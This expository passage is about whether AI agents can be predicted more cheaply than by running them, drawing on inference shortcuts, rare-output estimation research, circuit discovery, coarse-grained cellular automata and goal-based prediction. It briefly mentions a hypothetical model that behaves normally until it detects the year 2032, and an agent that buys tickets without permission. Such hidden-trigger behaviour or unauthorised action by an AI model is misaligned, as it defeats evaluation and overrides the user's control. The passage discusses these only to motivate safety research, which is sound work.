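An agent that can write files to a disk has more memory than its context window provides. If somebody keeps adding disks, the agent and its storage together can have an unlimited number of states. This is the case where Azadi's proof of undecidability applies, though the network alone remains finite.

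### Shortcuts that run a cheaper network

Engineers have found several ways to make a model faster while keeping its output the same or nearly the same. One is quantisation, which stores each weight in fewer bits. For every token of our 70-billion-weight model, a chip has to fetch 140 gigabytes from memory at 16 bits per weight and 35 at 4 bits. The number of multiplications stays the same, but each handles numbers with fewer bits. Rounding the weights changes the scores slightly. If two tokens have nearly equal scores, the rounded model may pick a different one than the original would, and the two texts diverge from there.

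In distillation, engineers train a small network to reproduce the outputs of a large one. If the small network has a tenth of the weights, it needs about a tenth of the operations per token, plus the computation for training it once. It predicts the large network's outputs more accurately when new inputs resemble the ones it was trained on.

Speculative decoding uses a small network and a large one to produce exactly what the large one would have written alone. The small network drafts, say, four tokens. The large network then processes all four in a single pass, which also gives its own choice at each position. The software keeps the drafted tokens before the first disagreement and puts the large network's choice there. If all four agree, the pass also gives a fifth token.

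The saving depends on the acceptance rate, the share of drafted tokens that match the large network's output. Suppose each drafted token independently has an 80% chance of matching. A pass then yields 1 + 0.8 + 0.8² + 0.8³ + 0.8⁴ ≈ 3.4 tokens on average, so 10,000 tokens take about 3,000 passes of the large network instead of 10,000. But the large network also processes the drafted tokens that the software throws away. If the small network has 7 billion weights, the two networks together perform about 60% more operations than the large network would alone. Speculative decoding still saves time because the large network can check several tokens in parallel.

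The small network takes little compute to run on its own. At an 80% acceptance rate, though, its chance of getting 100 tokens in a row right without the checks would be 0.8¹⁰⁰, or about one in five billion. A small network that is usually right about the next word may therefore be almost useless for predicting a page word for word. It may still do well on a coarser question, such as which flight the page recommends.

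These methods save at most a constant factor of compute, like a look-up table that jumps several steps of an automaton, and such a saving is compatible with irreducibility. A student with a tenth of the weights needs a tenth of the compute, whether it runs for a hundred tokens or a million. The student is also a neural network that has to be run step by step.

### Estimating outputs without running inputs

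The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit organisation that works on the safety of AI systems, is looking for a different kind of shortcut. *Competing with sampling* describes ARC's aim as doing better than random sampling at understanding a network's outputs. Sampling, which means running the network on many inputs and counting what happens, fails for rare events. If an output occurs for one input in a million, a test with 10,000 random inputs has a 99% chance of missing it. *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) gives the example of a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032.

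In an early comparison on small language models, methods that still run the network did better. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) tested several estimators on eight kinds of text, including English, Spanish and hexadecimal code. Two used importance sampling, which picks inputs that make the rare output more likely and then corrects for that choice. Two others fitted a probability distribution to numbers inside the network and extended it to the rare cases. Importance sampling had average error scores between 2.2 and 3.3, compared with 3.8 to 6.1 for the fitted distributions and 6.5 to 6.9 for giving the same answer every time.

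Wu, Lecomte and colleagues at ARC (2026) reported a case where analysing the weights clearly beats sampling, in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*. They studied multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), networks without attention in which each layer multiplies its inputs by the weights and then applies a simple function, such as replacing negative numbers with zero. The task was to estimate the average output of a network with particular weights over random inputs from a normal distribution.

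A neuron's average output can sometimes be calculated from its weights without sampling. Suppose a neuron computes 3x + 4y, where x and y are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and outputs zero if the result is negative. The sum is normally distributed with standard deviation √(3² + 4²) = 5, so the average output is 5/√(2π), or about 1.99. Estimating that to within 1% by sampling would typically take about 21,000 random inputs.

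In deeper layers this gets harder, because the numbers arriving there are correlated and no longer follow a normal distribution. Wu and colleagues therefore track the distribution approximately, using quantities called cumulants. The first-order cumulants are the means of the numbers in a layer, the second-order ones are their variances and covariances, and the higher orders measure how far the distribution departs from a normal one. Their algorithm starts with the cumulants of the input and updates them layer by layer. Multiplying by the weights changes cumulants in a simple way, and the algorithm uses the first few terms of a series for the step that removes negative numbers. The first-order cumulants at the last layer are the estimate.

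The user chooses K, the highest order of statistic the algorithm tracks. In a network with n neurons per layer, the algorithm's average squared error shrinks like 1/nᴷ as n grows. Tracking means and covariances (K = 2) takes about as many operations as running n inputs through the network, but the squared error shrinks like 1/n², compared with 1/n for sampling that many inputs. More generally, Wu and colleagues prove that for a fixed number of layers and a small enough target error, the best version of their algorithm needs about 1/n as many operations as sampling.

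They checked this on networks of width 256, using 17 billion random inputs per network to find the true averages. With two hidden layers, the best versions were about 1,000 times more efficient than sampling, and with four layers 10 to 100 times. With eight layers, they began to do worse than sampling when K reached 4. The algorithm also did much better than sampling on rare events. Using about as many operations as 5,695 samples take, it estimated probabilities around one in 600,000 with a relative error below 30%. That many samples would nearly always contain no such event.

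These networks were untrained and had random weights. Training gives weights a structure that the error analysis does not cover, and Wu and colleagues expect that an estimator for trained networks would need information about how training produced the weights. This may be why their method did slightly worse than ordinary training when they used it to train a small network to imitate another. The efficiency figures also count arithmetic operations rather than running time, most of which is taken up by minor operations that the researchers have not yet optimised.

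Even so, the result limits what one can infer from the amount of computation in a forward pass. An average over all inputs is a fact about the network's behaviour, and for these networks one can find it from the weights with far less computation than running enough inputs would take. The method does not help with a single input, because one pass gives the exact answer and the algorithm takes as much computation as many passes. For a browsing agent, how often it would buy a ticket without permission is an average of this kind, while its next click depends on a single input.

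Wu and colleagues make what they call a bold conjecture, that analysis can match any sampling method, given knowledge of how the weights came about. If it is true, one could estimate how often one chess program beats another without having them play a game. They also suggest testing it on the average behaviour of cellular automata, which would show whether averages for systems like Rule 110 can be found with little computation.

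### Looking for a smaller network inside the large one

Another way to predict a network's behaviour with less computation would be to find the part that produces it. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who try to explain networks by their internal parts, look for a "circuit", a small subset of the neurons that produces some behaviour by itself. (These are not the circuits of logic gates in TC⁰.) If a hundredth of the neurons determined which flight an agent picks, one could predict the choice by running only those.

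Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, studied how hard it is to find such circuits in MLPs. They proved that it is NP-complete to decide whether some set of at most u neurons gives the same output as the whole network on one given input. The problem remains hard when the network is shallow, or when the circuit only has to be close to the smallest possible size.

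A circuit that matches the network on one given input, however, does not help with prediction, because checking the match requires running the network on that input, which already gives the answer. A predictor needs a circuit that agrees with the network on inputs nobody has tried yet. Adolfi and colleagues show that finding a small circuit that agrees on all inputs is complete for a class called Σ₂ᵖ. Such problems combine two searches, in this case one for a circuit and, for each candidate, one for an input on which it fails. Theorists believe that these problems are harder than NP-complete ones.

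Some weaker requirements are easy to meet. Adolfi and colleagues call a circuit quasi-minimal if it reproduces the output and contains at least one neuron whose removal would change that output. Suppose we switch off a network's neurons one at a time, in any order, for a given input. The output is right at the start and, we may assume, wrong once all the neurons are off, so at some step it must change from right to wrong. The neurons still on just before that step form a quasi-minimal circuit. Repeatedly testing the midpoint of the remaining range finds such a step among a million neurons in about twenty tests.

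Such a circuit may still contain many components it doesn't need. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, illustrate this with a toy network that outputs 1 when an odd number of its components are 1. The first component copies the input x₂, and the second and third both copy x₁. Together, these three output x₂, because the two copies of x₁ cancel out. Removing any single component makes the output wrong, but removing both copies of x₁ leaves it correct, so the first component is enough. A method that tries removing components one at a time can therefore stop with all three still in the circuit.

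Hadad and colleagues used software that proves properties of neural networks to find circuits in image-recognition models. Each circuit is proven to agree with the full model, within a set margin, across a whole region of inputs. Circuits they found by testing on samples could fail after tiny changes to the input. The proofs rule out such failures, but only for inputs close to the chosen examples.

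These hardness results concern the search for a predictor that takes little compute to run. The compute spent on the search would be spread over every later prediction. The results give a reason why people may fail to find a small circuit that predicts a network, but they do not show that no such circuit exists. They are also worst-case results, so trained networks might have a structure that makes the search easier, although Adolfi and colleagues think the evidence so far points the other way.

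### The digital copy

Anyone who has an agent's weights can predict what it will do by running a copy on faster hardware. Suppose the agent takes ten minutes to choose a flight. A copy that gets the same input and runs twenty times faster makes the same choice in thirty seconds, more than nine minutes before the agent does. The prediction can be exact, including the position of each click.

The copy needs the same random draws as the original, unless the software always takes the highest-scoring token. It also has to round numbers the same way. Computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions can affect a sum. If we round to whole numbers, 0.4 + 0.4 + 1 gives 2 when added from the left, because 0.8 rounds to 1, and gives 1 when added from the right, because 1.4 rounds to 1. Different chips may add in different orders, and when two tokens have nearly the same score, a tiny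 difference can change the text from there on.

The websites are a bigger obstacle, because the copy needs to see the same pages as the original, but sooner. If the owner has a replica of the airline's website, as researchers do for agents in a test environment, the copy can run ahead. On the live site, the copy would look up fares ten minutes before the original does, and the fares might change in between. The copy's own searches and clicks could even help change them, for example by holding the last cheap seat.

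When these conditions hold, the copy performs every operation the original does. This method therefore fits the premise that predicting a network takes as much computation as running it. Yet the forecast is exact, arrives before the original's output, and uses no description of the agent's goals.

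## How a coarse description can be predictable when the fine one is not

Running a copy of an agent predicts its every click, and irreducibility likewise concerns exact outcomes. Most users, though, only want to know which ticket the agent will pick. The physicists Navot Israeli and Nigel Goldenfeld investigated whether coarse questions like this can be easy to answer when the exact ones are hard. They tested Wolfram's 256 simplest cellular automata, first in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems* (2004) and at greater length in *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems* (2006).

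### Blocks, a map and a new rule

Their procedure starts from a rule A and has three steps. First, they divide the row into blocks of N cells. A cell affects only its immediate neighbours in one step, so the colours of a block N steps later depend only on that block and the blocks on either side. Second, they choose a map P that turns each block into a single coarse cell. P has to give some different blocks the same colour, or the new picture would contain as much detail as the old one. Third, they look for a rule B for the coarse cells that satisfies

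P(Aᴺ(x, y, z)) = B(P(x), P(y), P(z))

for all blocks x, y and z. Here Aᴺ(x, y, z) is what the middle block y becomes after N steps of A. The left side runs the old rule for N steps and then coarse-grains the result. The right side coarse-grains first and then runs the new rule once. If the two sides always agree for one step of B, they agree for any number of steps, so anyone who only needs the coarse picture can run B and ignore A.

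Rule 146 shows how this works. A cell turns black if the left neighbour, the cell and the right neighbour are 111, 100 or 001 (where 1 is black), and otherwise it turns white. The patterns look random, and Israeli and Goldenfeld thought the rule might be irreducible but had no proof. They replaced each block of three cells with one coarse cell, which was black only if all three cells were black.

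Suppose three neighbouring cells are black after one step. Their colours depend on five cells in the previous row, a, b, c, d and e. The triples abc, bcd and cde must each be 111, 100 or 001, because only those produce black. If abc is 100, then bcd starts with 00 and must be 001, so cde starts with 01, which none of the three patterns does. If abc is 001, then bcd starts with 01, which is also impossible. So abc is 111, and the other two triples must then be 111 as well. Three black cells in a row can therefore come only from five, five only from seven, and seven only from nine. After three steps, a block of three cells is all black exactly when it and both neighbouring blocks were all black, which is Rule 128 applied to coarse cells.

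Rule 128 is easy to predict because each stretch of black cells loses one cell at each end per step. Rule 146 follows Rule 128 at a coarser scale. If its row is divided into blocks of three cells, and a block counts as black only when all three cells are black, then every three steps of Rule 146 change the blocks as one step of Rule 128 would. So after 999,999 steps of Rule 146, a block is all black exactly when the 2,000,001 cells centred on it were all black at the start. Checking this takes one pass over the starting row, whereas simulating Rule 146 would take about a trillion cell updates.

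The same map fails for blocks of two. Under Rule 146, the row 100001 turns into 1001 and then 11, while 000000 stays white. The starting blocks 10, 00 and 01 all map to white, as do 00, 00 and 00, yet the middle block ends up black in the first case and white in the second. Rule B would need two different outputs for the same input, so no such rule exists.

Israeli and Goldenfeld distinguish two ways in which a coarse description can leave out detail. Sometimes the difference between two merged blocks dies out after a few steps. But when Rule 146 is coarse-grained to Rule 128, replacing one block with another that also maps to white can change the fine pattern over an ever wider area. The coarse row stays exactly the same, because every changed block still maps to the same color as before.

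### How many rules have a coarse version

Israeli and Goldenfeld tried every way of assigning black or white to the colourings of a block, for blocks of up to four cells. A four-cell block has 16 colourings, which gives 2¹⁶ − 2 = 65,534 maps, excluding the two that give every block the same colour. Five-cell blocks have more than four billion maps, so for larger blocks they started by merging just two colourings, then merged any others that the equation required until it held. The coarse rules found this way often have many colours.

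They found a coarse version for 240 of the 256 rules, including many whose patterns look random. The 16 exceptions were Rules 30, 45, 106 and 154 and their counterparts with left and right, black and white, or both swapped. They did not know whether these rules have no coarse version or the search had not gone far enough. No rule that behaved simply had a complicated black-and-white coarse version.

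Song and Grochow (2020), in *An Improved Algorithm for Coarse-Graining Cellular Automata*, extended the black-and-white search to blocks of seven cells. Trying every map at that size would take about 10²⁸ years at a millisecond each. Their program fills in the map one block at a time and backtracks as soon as the equation fails, which made the search possible on a laptop. It found 56 new pairs of rules, all with blocks of five or six cells. Nobody has a way to prove that a list of such pairs is complete.

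With blocks of two, about a third of the 256 rules have a black-and-white coarse version, even though the equation imposes far more conditions than P has entries. Among randomly chosen rules with four colours, Israeli and Goldenfeld found one success in about 16 million attempts. They attribute the difference to regularity, since eight entries of the original rule determine the entire huge table of a rule for blocks. Their experiments support this explanation, but they did not prove it.

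### Predictable but uninformative

Even Rule 110, which is universal, has a coarse version. Rule 110 never produces the pattern 01010, which can appear only in the starting row. If P makes the coarse cell black for 01010 and white for the other 31 blocks of five cells, every coarse cell is white after one coarse step. The coarse version is therefore Rule 0, which turns every cell white. Its forecast takes no computation and is always right, but it is the same for every starting row and rules out only a pattern that Rule 110 can never produce.

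Israeli and Goldenfeld describe this result as trivial, but some accounts of their work leave that out. For example, *Interdisciplinarity in Socio-economics, mathematical analysis and predictability of complex systems* (2008) reports that Rule 110 became "a much simpler predictable system". The other coarse versions they found for Rule 110 have the opposite problem. They discard only differences that die out, so they keep all of the rule's complicated long-run behaviour. One uses blocks of six cells and has 63 colours in place of the 64 possible blocks. Another uses blocks of twelve and eliminates 1,131 of the 4,096 possible blocks.

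Nearly any automaton would pass the test that Rule 110 passes. Song and Grochow point out that a rule reduces to Rule 0 whenever some block can never arise, and Israeli and Goldenfeld's experiments with random rules suggest that almost all automata have such a block if the blocks are large enough. We therefore learn very little about a system from the bare fact that it has a predictable coarse description.

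How much the coarse version of Rule 146 helps depends on the starting row. If each cell is black or white with equal probability, a given coarse cell is black after three steps with probability 1/2⁹, or one in 512, and after six steps with probability one in 32,768. For such rows, "white" is almost always the right forecast, and making it doesn't require Rule 128. Rule 128 is useful for rows with long black stretches, because it predicts exactly how fast they shrink.

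Albert and Culik designed a universal automaton with 14 colours and left some entries of its table open. Israeli and Goldenfeld filled these in so that the cell keeps its colour in those cases, and found a coarse version with four colours in which nothing ever changes. The coarse version shows where three kinds of lasting structure are and leaves out the more complicated details. This case is more informative because the forecast depends on the starting row but still takes almost no computation.

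### Closure in a system with chance

The equation for blocks is a strict form of closure. A system has closure when its higher-level state is enough to predict its next higher-level state, and low-level details would not improve the prediction. Closure also applies to systems that involve chance, such as Markov chains, which move between states with probabilities that depend only on the current state. For example, two simplified booking agents might compare fares on two websites and then hand control back to the user, who gives them a new request.

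| Current state | Next: site 1 | Next: site 2 | Next: hands back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Site 1, either agent | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| Site 2, steady agent | 10% | 70% | 20% |
| Site 2, uneven agent | 10% | 30% | 60% |
| Handed back, either agent | 50% | 50% | 0% |

Suppose we merge the two sites into a single state, "comparing". The steady agent has a 20% chance of handing back at each step from either site, so the merged system is a Markov chain with two states. The chance that the agent is still comparing after ten steps is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. Knowing the site would not improve this forecast, so the merged description has closure.

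For the uneven agent, the chance is 20% from site 1 and 60% from site 2. The best forecast for someone who sees only "comparing" is 40% at every step, because a new request is equally likely to start at either site and the two sites remain equally likely while the agent continues. This forecast is correct on average, but anyone who can see the site can do better. *The Forward/Inverse Duality of Controlled Emergence* (2026) measures such failures by a closure error, which is the difference between the result of running the system before coarse-graining it and the result of coarse-graining it before running it. The error is zero for the steady agent and 20 percentage points at either site for the uneven agent.

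In *Software in the natural world*, Rosas, Geiger and colleagues (2024) develop closure into a general theory. They compare it to software. When a program computes c = a + b, the value of c depends on a and b but not on the details of the transistors that store them. They define three kinds of closure for a fine process X and a coarse process Z calculated from X.

Z is informationally closed when its past gives as much information about its future as the past of X does. That is, I(past Z; future Z) = I(past X; future Z), where I, the mutual information, is the number of bits by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. While the uneven agent is comparing, the merged label leaves 0.971 bits of uncertainty about whether the agent will hand back next. Knowing the site leaves 0.846 bits on average, so the merged description isn't informationally closed.

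Histories of the coarse process Z and of the fine process X can each be grouped by the forecast they give for Z's future. Z is causally closed if the two groupings match one to one, because the coarse level then contains every distinction that affects its future. Rosas and colleagues prove that causal closure and informational closure are equivalent.

Computational closure is a weaker condition. Histories of X that give the same forecast for X form one state of the simplest machine that predicts X. Z is computationally closed if merging some of these states yields the simplest machine that predicts Z. The uneven agent meets this condition, since merging its two sites gives the two states of the coarse machine. But this depends on the balance between the sites. If the uneven agent starts at site 1, it has a 20% chance of handing back at the first step and, if it continues, a 35% chance at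 the second, so the constant 40% no longer holds. The steady agent's 20% holds wherever it starts. Mathematicians call a chain like the steady agent's strongly lumpable, and one that can be merged only for certain starting conditions weakly lumpable.

In one example from Rosas and colleagues, 40 gas molecules sit in two connected chambers, and at each step a randomly chosen molecule may move to the other chamber. The molecules can be arranged in about a trillion ways. But the chance that the chosen molecule is on the left depends only on how many molecules are there, so a Markov chain with 41 states predicts the number on the left as well as the full description does. Another example is the Hopfield network, a simple model of memory made of neurons that are either on or off. If the network stores five patterns, five numbers measure how similar its current state is to each pattern. These numbers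 are enough to predict the next five, even if the network has thousands of neurons. This works because the designer calculates the connections directly from the stored patterns. Training may not give a language model's weights such a convenient form.

Rosas and colleagues' theory also has to deal with trivial cases. A coarse process that never changes is informationally closed, and so is pure noise. They identify such cases by checking whether the machine that predicts the process has only one state. They illustrate this with automata on a ring and a map that records whether the number of black cells is odd or even. Under Rule 150, counting black as 1 and white as 0, a cell's new colour is the sum modulo 2 of its own colour and its two neighbours' colours. Each old cell enters three sums, so the number of black cells stays odd or stays even, and the map preserves one bit of information about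 the starting row. Under Rule 60, each old cell enters two sums, so the number is always even after one step and carries no information.

Some critics think even non-trivial closure leaves out what matters. *Causal Emergence 2.0* (2025) argues that closure shows only that the higher level is consistent with the lower one. It gives an example of a fully consistent higher level that adds nothing to the lower level by the paper's measure of causation. This objection depends on the choice of measure, and Rosas and colleagues note that there is no agreed way to quantify causation. *Emergence* (2025), a review of the subject across the sciences, raises a related doubt about how the closures relate to novelty, which many consider essential to emergence.

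### Accuracy and cost

Closure doesn't guarantee that a forecast takes little computation, because someone has to find the coarse state first. Consider a booking agent in a test environment where the websites never change and the software always picks the highest-scoring token. We could map each state of the system to the ticket that the agent will eventually choose. This value stays the same throughout the run, so closure is perfect, and the forecast is informative. But finding the value at the start may require running the agent to the end. Israeli and Goldenfeld's maps avoid this problem because each one is applied to only a few cells at a time. Rosas and colleagues leave the question of how much computation the map takes to future work.

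*Optimal high-level descriptions of dynamical systems* (Wolpert, Grochow and colleagues, 2014) includes this cost in its framework. The framework starts from what someone wants to predict, called the observable. A researcher then chooses a map from fine to coarse states, a rule for how the coarse states change and a way to read off the observable. In one example, tracking the position and velocity of 1,000 birds in a flock takes 6,000 numbers. To predict only where the centre of the flock will be, 15 numbers might be enough: the flock's central position, its momentum and a rough description of its shape.

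The simplest version of their criterion is to minimise

K = κC + αE,

where C is the cost of computation, including the cost of finding the initial coarse state, and E measures the inaccuracy of the forecasts. The weights κ and α express how much the researcher cares about each. Suppose that someone wants to know whether the uneven agent will hand back next. Say that tracking the site costs 3 units of computation and tracking only the label "comparing" costs 1, and that E is the remaining uncertainty in bits. Then K is 3κ + 0.846α for the site and κ + 0.971α for the label. The site is the better description only if α is more than 16 times κ.

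A description has to be scored on both accuracy and computation, because accuracy alone would favour the complete description, as *A quantitative definition of organismality and its application to lichen* (2016) notes, and computation alone would favour a constant. Wolpert and colleagues criticise earlier definitions of a valid coarse-graining for accepting constants and noise. Under their own criterion, a constant scores badly if another description would forecast the observable much better with a reasonable amount of computation. If the observable is pure noise, no description can forecast it, so a constant loses no accuracy and takes the least computation. A constant would also be the best description of Rule 110 for someone whose only question was whether 01010 will appear, so the usefulness of the description the criterion picks depends on the question. Finding the description with the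 lowest K is often very hard, and no program can do it in general.

*Generalized Emergence through Coarse-Graining* (2026) takes a similar approach but does not tie it to a particular question. Merging histories that give the same forecast keeps all of the predictive information and never requires more memory. The paper counts the merging as a gain in efficiency only if it reduces memory and there was some predictive information to keep, which again excludes constants and noise.

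### Where the predictability comes from

A system that is irreducible at one level may or may not be predictable at a higher one. Rule 146 looks random but has a simple coarse version, because three black cells in a row can come only from five in a row on the previous step. That holds however hard the rest of the pattern is to predict. Rule 30 also looks random, but the searches described here found no coarse version of it. Rule 128 is simple to begin with, and pairing up its cells gives Rule 128 again.

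Israeli and Goldenfeld constructed an automaton in which each cell contains a letter and a digit. The letters follow Rule 110 and the digits follow Rule 128, and neither affects the other. The whole automaton is universal, but anyone who ignores the letters can easily make an informative forecast of the digits. The digits would be just as predictable if the letters followed Rule 0.

Israeli and Goldenfeld also conclude that coarse descriptions depend on both the system and the observer, because the rule determines which maps satisfy the equation and the observer chooses among them. Rule 146 has a coarse version regardless of anyone's computing power, but the decision to focus on black blocks depends on the observer's interests.

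If a booking agent's choice of ticket is predictable, it is because many different screenshots and sequences of clicks lead to the same ticket, not because each click involves billions of operations. An agent-level description has closure only if the agent's goals, its beliefs about the fares and the available choices determine what it does next. We could test this by keeping these fixed and changing something that should make no difference, such as an advertisement on the page. If the agent then buys a different ticket, the description has left out something that affects its choice.

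## What predicting an AI system from its goals costs and misses

The second premise of the argument for the autonomy of agents is that predicting a system from its goals takes little computation. But the predictor has to know the agent's goal, its options and what it believes about them, and work out which option serves the goal best. Each of these steps can take a lot of computation, and each can go wrong. Anyone can guess in a few seconds that the booking agent will look for the lowest fare, but even that guess depends on these steps.

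### Finding the goal and the options

A predictor already has the booking agent's goal because the user typed it. Without such an instruction, the predictor has to infer the goal from past behaviour, which usually fits more than one explanation. Suppose an agent choosing between a €100 ticket and a €120 ticket takes the cheaper one 73% of the time. A common model of choice, the Boltzmann rule, makes the probability of each option proportional to exp(βu), where u is the option's value to the agent and β measures how closely its choices follow those values. Under this rule, 73% means that β times the difference in value is about 1, so the agent may care a little about the €20 and choose carefully, or care a lot and choose carelessly.

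*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) avoids this ambiguity by fixing the scale of the values, but other ambiguities remain. The paper infers what language models prefer from how they played three games against a scripted partner. In one, each player receives ten tokens a round and decides how many to put into a common fund. A token in the fund returns less than one token to the player who gave it, but more than one to the two players together. A low contribution may mean that the model gives little weight to its partner's income, plans only one round ahead, or gives little weight to later rounds. The method therefore estimates four preference weights together with five parameters for imperfect choice, such as how often the model picks at random.

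Estimating a model's preferences takes data and computation. For each game, model and set of instructions, Abels and colleagues collected 1,400 episodes of one to five rounds. Their program tests each candidate set of preferences by solving the game to work out what a player with those preferences would do. This is quick with eleven possible moves and five rounds, and one can reuse the estimated preferences for many later predictions. In a larger game, testing each candidate would take a lot of computation.

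The predictor also needs to know what the agent believes. Abels and colleagues told the models which rule the partner would follow, because otherwise a contribution could reflect a mistaken guess about the partner. Someone who hasn't seen the booking website can predict that the agent will take the cheapest ticket, but not which ticket that is. And if the agent overlooks the cheapest fare because it is on the second page of results, a predictor who has seen all the fares but doesn't know about the oversight will name the wrong ticket.

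### Working out the best choice

Finding the lowest of n fares takes n steps, so for the booking agent the last step is easy. A strong chess program is a harder case, but nearly everyone can predict that it will beat an amateur. Elo ratings, which chess organisations calculate from past results, quantify this forecast. A player rated d points above the opponent scores on average 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)) points per game, counting a draw as half a point. If the program is rated 3,600 and the amateur 1,600, the amateur scores about one point in 100,000 games. The figure is rough because programs get their ratings mostly from games against other programs, but the calculation is short. The forecast needs more than the goal, because the amateur also wants to win and only past results show which of the two is good at it.

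Predicting the program's next move is much harder. A typical position has about 35 legal moves, so there are 35⁶, or about 1.8 billion, ways to play the next three moves by each side. Programs skip most of these and look much further ahead along the rest. Someone who knows only that the program is trying to win also has to find the good move, which may take as long a search as the program's own. Some moves, such as recapturing a queen, are easy to predict. But anyone who could predict every move could play as well as the program by making the predicted moves, so doing this with much less computation is as hard as building an equally strong program that uses much less computation.

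Programmers can sometimes predict a program's output without running all of it. AlphaGo, a program for the board game Go, combined a search with a neural network that suggests moves. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) point out in *Agents and Devices* that this network plays at a high level even without the search. One pass through it would give a decent guess at the full program's move, much as a small language model can draft tokens for a large one. But this shortcut runs part of the program's mechanism and doesn't use its goal.

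Sometimes neither the agent nor the predictor can work out the best action. For chess on n by n boards, mathematicians have proved that no method can decide in polynomial time, for every position, who wins with perfect play. Unlike the limits on predicting Rule 110 in parallel, this result doesn't rest on an unproved assumption. Unless P equals NP, there is also no polynomial-time method that finds the shortest delivery route for every map. If a courier firm asks an agent for the shortest route through 200 addresses, specialised software can often find it, but an agent that improvises would probably settle for a fairly good one. The goal doesn't determine which, because a huge number of routes are almost as short as the best. A predictor would therefore need a model of the agent's mistakes as well as its goal.

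We can still predict quite safely that the courier's agent will visit every address and that the chess program will win. Goals predict outcomes better than paths because many paths lead to the same outcome. The program can win through an enormous number of different games, and it adjusts its moves to whatever the amateur plays so that the game remains one of these. We can therefore predict the win from the program's goal without knowing which moves it will make.

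### Scoring a goal against a rival explanation

The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that we may treat a system as an agent with beliefs and desires when doing so helps predict it, and he took such success as evidence of a real pattern. But people can attribute a goal to almost anything. They could say, for example, that a falling stone wants to reach the ground. To tell whether a goal explains anything, we need to compare predictions based on it with those of a rival explanation that mentions no goals.

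Orseau and colleagues set up such a comparison. A "device" model links what a system has just perceived and done directly to its next action. An "agent" model consists of a goal and the assumption that the system mostly takes the actions that serve it best. If both kinds are equally likely at the start, Bayes' rule gives

P(agent | behaviour) = M_agent / (M_agent + M_device),

where M_agent is the probability of the observed behaviour averaged over all the agent models, and M_device is the same for the device models.

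The test used a triangle that moves around a grid with walls and four balloons. If the triangle is a device, its next step depends only on the kind of cell in front of it and the direction of its last step. If it is an agent, it heads for one of the balloons by the shortest route, apart from some errors.

Suppose the triangle is moving right across open floor and takes eight more steps to the right, straight towards a distant balloon and away from the other three. The device model starts by giving each of the four directions a chance of 1/4. Each time the triangle steps right, the model raises the chance of another step right, to 2/5, then 3/6, and finally 8/11. Multiplying the eight chances gives 1/165. The agent model for that balloon starts with a chance of 1/2 that the triangle takes the best step, because the model includes no assumption about how often the triangle errs. This chance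 rises to 2/3, then 3/4, and finally 8/9, and the product is 1/9. Since there are four equally likely balloons, M_agent is about 1/36. The probability that the triangle is an agent is therefore about 82%.

The longer runs in the paper gave clearer results. When the triangle took an efficient route to the magenta balloon, its path was about 940 times as likely under the agent models as under the device models. When it ran in circles for 25 steps, its path was more than 100 million times as likely under the device models. A triangle that moved at random had a 92% probability of being a device, although neither kind of model predicted its movement well.

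In one run, the triangle set off towards the magenta balloon but turned to the green one before arriving. Agent models did much worse than device models when their goal was fixed, but much better once Orseau and colleagues allowed the goal to change along the way. So whether the triangle is better described as an agent or a device depends on which goals the observer considers.

It also leaves out the computation that planning requires. Orseau and colleagues had to work out the best route to every balloon from every cell before they could score a single step. That is easy on a small grid, but scoring the goal "win at chess" in the same way would require perfect play. If only the length of a description counts and computing time is ignored, the advantage of agent models has a fixed limit, because a device model can include a general-purpose planner and imitate any agent model with a fixed amount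 of extra length.

A second measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), compares a goal with pure chance. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, define it for any number of decisions. For one decision among n options, it comes to

MEG = max over β of E[log p_β(action) − log(1/n)],

where p_β is the Boltzmann rule for the goal in question, and E is the average over what the system actually does. Their example is a mouse that goes towards a piece of cheese 80% of the time and away from it 20% of the time. The best β makes the rule's probabilities match these shares, so the average log probability is 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 = −0.50. A coin flip gives ln 0.5 = −0.69, so the mouse scores 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for two options, and one that moves at random scores 0.

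The score compares goal-based prediction only with chance, which is a weak baseline. A clockwork toy that always turned towards the smell of cheese would also score 0.69, though a device model would describe it perfectly. The score also depends on what the researcher counts as the target. Any system that always does the same thing in the same situation gets the top score for the goal of performing exactly those actions, so MacDermott and colleagues see little point in scoring a language model on the text it writes. A high score applies only to situations the system has actually been in, and the score may be intractable to calculate in complex environments.

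### Predicting choices from fitted preferences

Economists distinguish the preferences people state from those their choices reveal, and *Alignment Revisited* (2025) applies this distinction to language models. Revealed preferences can predict further choices of the same kind very well. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026), Zhou and Ackerman asked seven models to choose between pairs of outcomes, such as saving lives in one country or another. They then fitted a utility function, which gives each outcome a score, so that the bigger the gap between two scores, the more likely the model is to choose the higher one. On choices left out of the fitting, the scores predicted the model's choice 94.4% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing.

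Zhou and Ackerman then tested whether these preferences work as goals. They asked the same models to write essays, grant abstracts and reports on technical incidents, and to translate from Chinese. The prompt said that if the text won a competition, a sponsor would fund a certain outcome, which the model had ranked either high or low. A panel of other language models judged the texts without knowing what the sponsor had promised. Leaving out ties, the judges preferred the text written for the higher-ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, no better than chance. When the prompt instead stressed how important it was to do well, the text written under that prompt won 76.8% of the time. So the models could write better and the judges could tell, but offering a preferred outcome made no difference.

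This matters for the premise because we usually attribute a goal to a system to predict what it will do in a new kind of situation. In the study by Abels and colleagues, preferences fitted on 15 tests of fairness, generosity and concern for the environment did not consistently predict how the same models played the three games. Preferences fitted in one game did help predict play in the others. When the researchers instructed the models to hold particular priorities, the fitted preferences broadly reflected those instructions, but the weights varied between models and games.

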